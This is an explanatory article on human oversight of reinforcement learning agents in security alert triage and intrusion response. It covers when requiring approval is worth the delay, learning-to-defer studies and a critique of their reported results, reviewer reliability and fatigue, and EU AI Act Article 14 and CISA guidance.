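A veto also affects what a DQN learns. Suppose the agent chooses to isolate a laptop, an operator refuses, and the attacker then spreads from that laptop to other machines. If the program stores "isolate" in the replay memory with the bad outcome, the agent will learn that isolation works badly. The program has to store "wait" instead, because that is the action that took place. A DQN can learn from that record even though it didn't choose to wait.

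### When asking first is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows when approval makes sense. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, W the cost of acting wrongly, and c the share of mistaken proposals that the reviewer catches. Let h be the harm that a real attack does per minute, and t the number of minutes the agent waits. Asking first is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × c × W > p × h × t

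The left side is the expected saving from mistakes that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the expected harm from waiting. In these invented cases, the review takes five minutes and a real attack does 1 unit of harm per minute:

| Case | p | c | W | Saving | Harm from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, doubtful alert | 1/16 | 0.8 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.31 | Ask first |
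| Laptop, strong evidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.40 | 4.50 | Act first |
| Controller, strong evidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 500 | 40 | 4.50 | Ask first |
| Laptop, doubtful alert, careless reviewer | 1/16 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Act first |

The 1/16 is the share of real attacks among the alerts from Rushendra and colleagues' best detector. At that precision, requiring approval prevents a lot of needless disruption. In the last row, the reviewer approves almost everything, so the approval step only adds delay.

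The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and the justified actions that the reviewer refuses. Both make requiring approval less attractive, and they depend on which alerts reach the reviewer and how well the reviewer judges them.

### Choosing which alerts people see

Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, studied this problem with real alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's alerts, can investigate only some of them. The researchers compared three ways to choose which ones to escalate:

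- A PPO agent learned from rewards for catching threats, acting quickly and avoiding false alarms.
- An isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random, picked out alerts that it could separate from the rest in few splits.
- An autoencoder, trained to reconstruct benign alerts, picked out those it reconstructed badly.

The models were trained on 559,792 alerts from 270 days and tested on 74,909 from the next 90 days. Analysts had already judged every test alert, and about half were threats. The PPO agent treated each alert as a separate problem, with a discount factor of zero.

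Their main measure is the benign escalation fraction (BEF):

BEF = FP / (FP + TP)

BEF is the share of escalated alerts that turn out to be benign, or 1 minus precision. If a system escalates 100 alerts and seven are benign, its BEF is 0.07. The strictest limit in the study was 0.10. The measure suits a team with limited time because it shows how much of that time goes to false alarms. It doesn't count threats that the system never escalates, so a system could get a perfect score of 0 by escalating one obvious attack and ignoring the rest.

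Many alerts had identical values for the seven features that the isolation forest and autoencoder used, leaving only 503 distinct patterns. The researchers therefore grouped the alerts into 503 clusters and ranked those. They also reported results for individual alerts:

| Measure | PPO | Autoencoder | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEF, top 32 clusters | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| BEF, top 10,487 alerts | 0.503 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
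| AUC | 0.488 | 0.715 | 0.713 |

AUC is the probability that a method scores a random threat above a random benign alert, so 0.5 is chance.

### Was PPO really perfect?

Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute the 0.000 to their reward design. In the last 100 of 150 training passes, they rewarded the agent for keeping its BEF low, and conclude that this mattered more than correcting for the limits of learning from old data.

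The rest of their results make a perfect score hard to believe. When individual alerts were measured, half of those PPO escalated were benign, about the same as choosing at random. The researchers attribute this to arbitrary tie-breaking. But they also gave analysts 3,027 alerts from PPO's top 32 clusters, and only 43.3% were threats, whereas a BEF of 0.000 would mean that none of the alerts in those clusters was benign.

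The isolation forest has the same problem. The researchers say its top 55 clusters contained no benign alerts, yet only 37.7% of the alerts they drew from those clusters were threats. Counting whole clusters instead of alerts doesn't explain the scores either, because the autoencoder's 0.007 would then be less than a quarter of one cluster.

In an earlier draft, PPO had a BEF of about 0.5 and failed every limit. According to the published list of corrections, the changes came from a reversed score in the isolation forest, but that error wouldn't affect PPO. The move from individual alerts to clusters is a more likely cause.

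The evidence for the reward is also weak. When the researchers retrained PPO on six simple features instead of 128 learned ones, they reported a BEF of 0.079 and called this an 84% deterioration. An increase from zero can't be expressed as a percentage, but a fall from 0.503 to 0.079 is an improvement of 84%. The retrained agent's AUC also rose from 0.488 to 0.752, so the smaller set of features seems to have helped. Because the experiment changed the features, it can't isolate the effect of the reward. The BEF of 0.079 is also doubtful, since the reported precision of 0.716 implies a BEF of 0.284.

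A much simpler method, using only the category that the company's monitoring software had already assigned to each alert, might have beaten all three. The category alone had an AUC of 0.995. That score may be partly circular, because analysts who saw the category could have followed it in their verdicts. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking a related possibility before deployment, that past verdicts had shaped the software's categories.

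The two anomaly detectors also did worse than random selection when the researchers moved them, without retraining, to a government health agency with different monitoring software. Between 37% and 39% of the alerts they escalated were benign, compared with 34% of those chosen at random. A review queue that works well at one organisation may therefore waste reviewers' time at another.

### Reviewers disagree

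The most useful part of the study for human oversight is a small experiment with four of the company's own analysts. Three of them reviewed the same 2,000 alerts, without seeing the models' scores or the earlier verdicts:

| Analyst | Share escalated | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| A2 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| A4 | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% |

A1 found nearly every threat, while A2 missed about 95% of them and escalated mostly benign alerts. They agreed no more often than they would have by chance. If an organisation had required a person's approval, its protection would have depended heavily on which of them was on duty.

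The experiment probably understates what analysts can do, because each session lasted only about 45 minutes, or less than a second and a half for each of the 2,000 alerts. Another analyst went through the 3,027 alerts from PPO's clusters at more than one a second and still matched the recorded verdict on all of them, so at least some analysts were probably sorting alerts in bulk by a visible feature. However, a reviewer with thousands of alerts to clear may well do the same rather than investigate each one carefully.

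Giving reviewers better information seems to improve their decisions. ContextBuddy is a tool that learns from analysts' past choices which background information to show with an alert. In a trial with 13 non-experts, those using it classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time to check each one. Experienced analysts may already know where to look and so gain less. In simulations that used trained agents in place of analysts, the tool raised F1 by only 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on another.

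### An agent that learns when to ask

In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the double DQN to decide when an alert needs a person. They call the system learning to defer with human feedback (L2DHF).

Four classifiers first vote on whether an alert is critical, high, medium, low or normal. If an analyst has already checked an identical alert, the system reuses the analyst's answer. Otherwise, the DQN chooses between accepting the classifiers' label and deferring to an analyst. Its state includes the label and measures of how closely the alert resembles ones that analysts have checked.

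When the agent defers an alert, the analyst's answer determines the reward. The agent loses 5 points if the label was already right and earns 1 to 9 points, depending on the alert's true priority, if it was wrong. Accepting a label always earns zero.

These numbers determine how sure the agent should be before it interrupts someone. If a critical alert has a probability q of being mislabelled, deferring it earns 9q − 5(1 − q) on average, which is positive when q is above 5/14. The same calculation for each priority, ignoring later rewards, gives:

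| True priority | Reward for deferring a wrong label | Defer if the chance of a wrong label is above |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9 | 36% |
| High | 7 | 42% |
| Medium | 5 | 50% |
| Low | 3 | 63% |
| Normal | 1 | 83% |

The agent doesn't know the true priority in advance, so in practice it has to learn an average over the possibilities.

This reward partly solves the problem of missing labels after deployment. The agent needs an analyst's answer only for alerts that it defers, because accepting a label earns zero whether the label is right or wrong. But this also means the agent gets no feedback when it accepts a wrong label. It can discover the mistake only if it later defers a similar alert, which it sometimes does at random. These random deferrals do less damage than the random restores a response agent makes while exploring.

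### What deferral did to errors and workload

Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of work with about 400 alerts an hour. One analyst had 48 minutes per hour to review alerts, and each review took from one minute for a normal alert to four and a half for a critical one. Ten critical alerts would therefore take 45 of the 48 minutes.

On UNSW-NB15, a set of labelled traffic records, the classifiers alone gave the wrong priority to 1,344 critical alerts. A simpler deferral rule, which sent an alert to the analyst whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed, reduced this number to 1,154, and L2DHF reduced it to 197.

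The result on CIC-IDS-2017 is probably much worse, even though it looks better. Reported accuracy on critical alerts rose from 62.4% to 100%, but the 100% covers only the 348 critical alerts that L2DHF processed before the analyst's time ran out, and excludes the 205 it never reached.

Those 205 alerts probably needed human review the most. The system sorts alerts by the classifiers' label before passing them to the agent, so a critical alert mislabelled as normal goes to the back of the queue. In the researchers' error count for this dataset, the classifiers had labelled every misclassified critical alert "normal". They labelled about 345 of the 553 critical alerts correctly, almost exactly the number that L2DHF processed. If these were mostly the same alerts, accuracy over all 553 was about 63%, hardly better than without the agent.

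A designer could reduce this problem by reserving part of the analyst's time for alerts labelled normal, chosen by the agent or at random.

The effect on workload is also smaller than the 37% reduction in the abstract suggests. That figure compares the agent with its own earlier behaviour on UNSW-NB15, where it deferred 16 alerts an hour in the first 500 hours and 10 in the last 500. The simpler rule deferred far fewer alerts throughout, although it also corrected far fewer mistakes. Part of the fall probably came from less exploration, because by the published formula the agent made about 38% of its choices at random in the first 500 hours and 8% in the last 500.

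On CIC-IDS-2017, L2DHF deferred 13 alerts an hour to the analyst, compared with 16 for the simpler rule. Jalalvand and colleagues count this as a lighter workload, but 13 serious alerts can take longer than 16 minor ones. L2DHF also left about 363 alerts an hour unprocessed because the analyst had no time left.

These experiments used the dataset's labels in place of a human analyst. Jalalvand and colleagues assume the labels are always right, so every deferral produced a correct answer. With reviewers like those at the telecommunications company, many answers would be wrong, and L2DHF would store each one and apply it to every later identical alert. Jalalvand and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest having several analysts check an alert before the system stores the answer, or having experts audit the stored answers.

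*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, also criticises the simulated feedback and the unusual accuracy measure. Jalalvand and colleagues name and describe all three of their baselines, so the survey is wrong to say that the study doesn't disclose them.

Better evidence of reduced workload comes from a system that doesn't use reinforcement learning. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a classifier that learned from analysts' decisions in a working SOC. Over six months, it cut the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%.

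### Setting a limit on automatic mistakes

L2DHF has no fixed limit on how many threats it may wrongly accept. *Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026) adds such limits to an existing model without retraining it. The system escalates alerts with high scores, closes those with low scores, and sends the rest to an analyst.

It sets the two thresholds from a separate batch of labelled alerts. The upper threshold is high enough that, on average, no more than a chosen share of benign alerts would exceed it. The lower one is low enough that no more than a chosen share of threats would fall below it. In the standard version of this method, the limit on missed threats can be no smaller than 1/(n + 1) with n labelled threats, so a 1% limit requires at least 99. With too few labelled threats, the system stops closing alerts automatically because it can't guarantee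 the limit.

In a simulated SOC with a reinforcement learning agent, the method automated 73.7% of decisions when both error limits were set to 1%. The actual error rates were 0.99% for benign alerts and 1.01% for threats. About half of the alerts deferred to analysts were threats, so analysts would have spent their time on uncertain cases.

The limits depend on new alerts resembling the labelled ones. When the researchers moved four classifiers to a different dataset and recalibrated them on labelled data from it, the share of alerts deferred rose to between 79% and 99% for the worst affected classifiers. Deferring is safer than making confident mistakes, but analysts have to review the extra alerts. With 10,000 alerts a day and two minutes for each review, deferring 26% would take about 87 hours of analysts' time a day. Deferring 79% would take about 263 hours, which few organisations could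 suddenly provide.

A 1% limit can also be too loose when attacks are rare. It allows the same false positive rate as the detector in the million-flow example, so the organisation would need a far stricter limit if escalation led straight to a block.

### Tired reviewers and automatic reviewers

Too many deferred alerts can also make each review worse. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most work on deferral assumes people are always equally reliable, although fatigue and cognitive biases affect their judgement. Their method uses a record of the expert's recent results to decide whether to defer the next case.

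*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates experts who improve as they warm up and then get worse as their workload accumulates. Deferring a case to an expert now can therefore make that expert less reliable on later cases. This makes deferral a sequential problem, which suits reinforcement learning better than sorting unrelated traffic records does.

These methods require a measure of each reviewer's reliability. An organisation could get one by occasionally inserting past alerts with known answers into the queue, which would also show whether reviewers were approving everything they saw.

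Some designers address the shortage of reviewers by having another model do the review. In *I2C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026), a language model investigates an alert by querying the recorded traffic, and a second model checks whether the evidence supports the verdict. If it doesn't, the investigation continues. The full process achieved an F1 of 0.731 on infiltration attacks, up from 0.515 for a verdict based only on the initial evidence.

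The gain came from the whole investigation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the second model. A model that reviews recorded traffic also can't account for a doctor needing a particular laptop this afternoon unless someone has given it that information. It could reduce how many weak proposals reach people, but it doesn't give anyone in the organisation the power to refuse one. Zhang and colleagues' C-MADF goes further by passing a decision to a person when its two agents disagree too much or its explanation score is too low.

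### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires designers to make high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

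The article requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. An automatic block that an operator could quickly reverse might therefore be acceptable, while an agent that could stop a controller would need stronger safeguards.

But many intrusion response agents probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. Under Recital 55, components meant solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. A recital guides how a law is interpreted and creates no separate obligation, but this one makes it hard to argue that an agent is high-risk merely because it protects a power company's network from intruders. A system that also manages a plant's physical safety could be high-risk, because cybersecurity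 isn't its only purpose.

The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for the listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products that already come under certain EU safety laws.

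Official guidance on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, doesn't depend on the Act's definition of high risk. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in these systems. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for overseeing the AI and to make sure the equipment can continue or stop safely if the AI fails. For an intrusion response agent, that would mean testing whether staff can run the plant with the agent switched off, including while the blocks it imposed are still in place.
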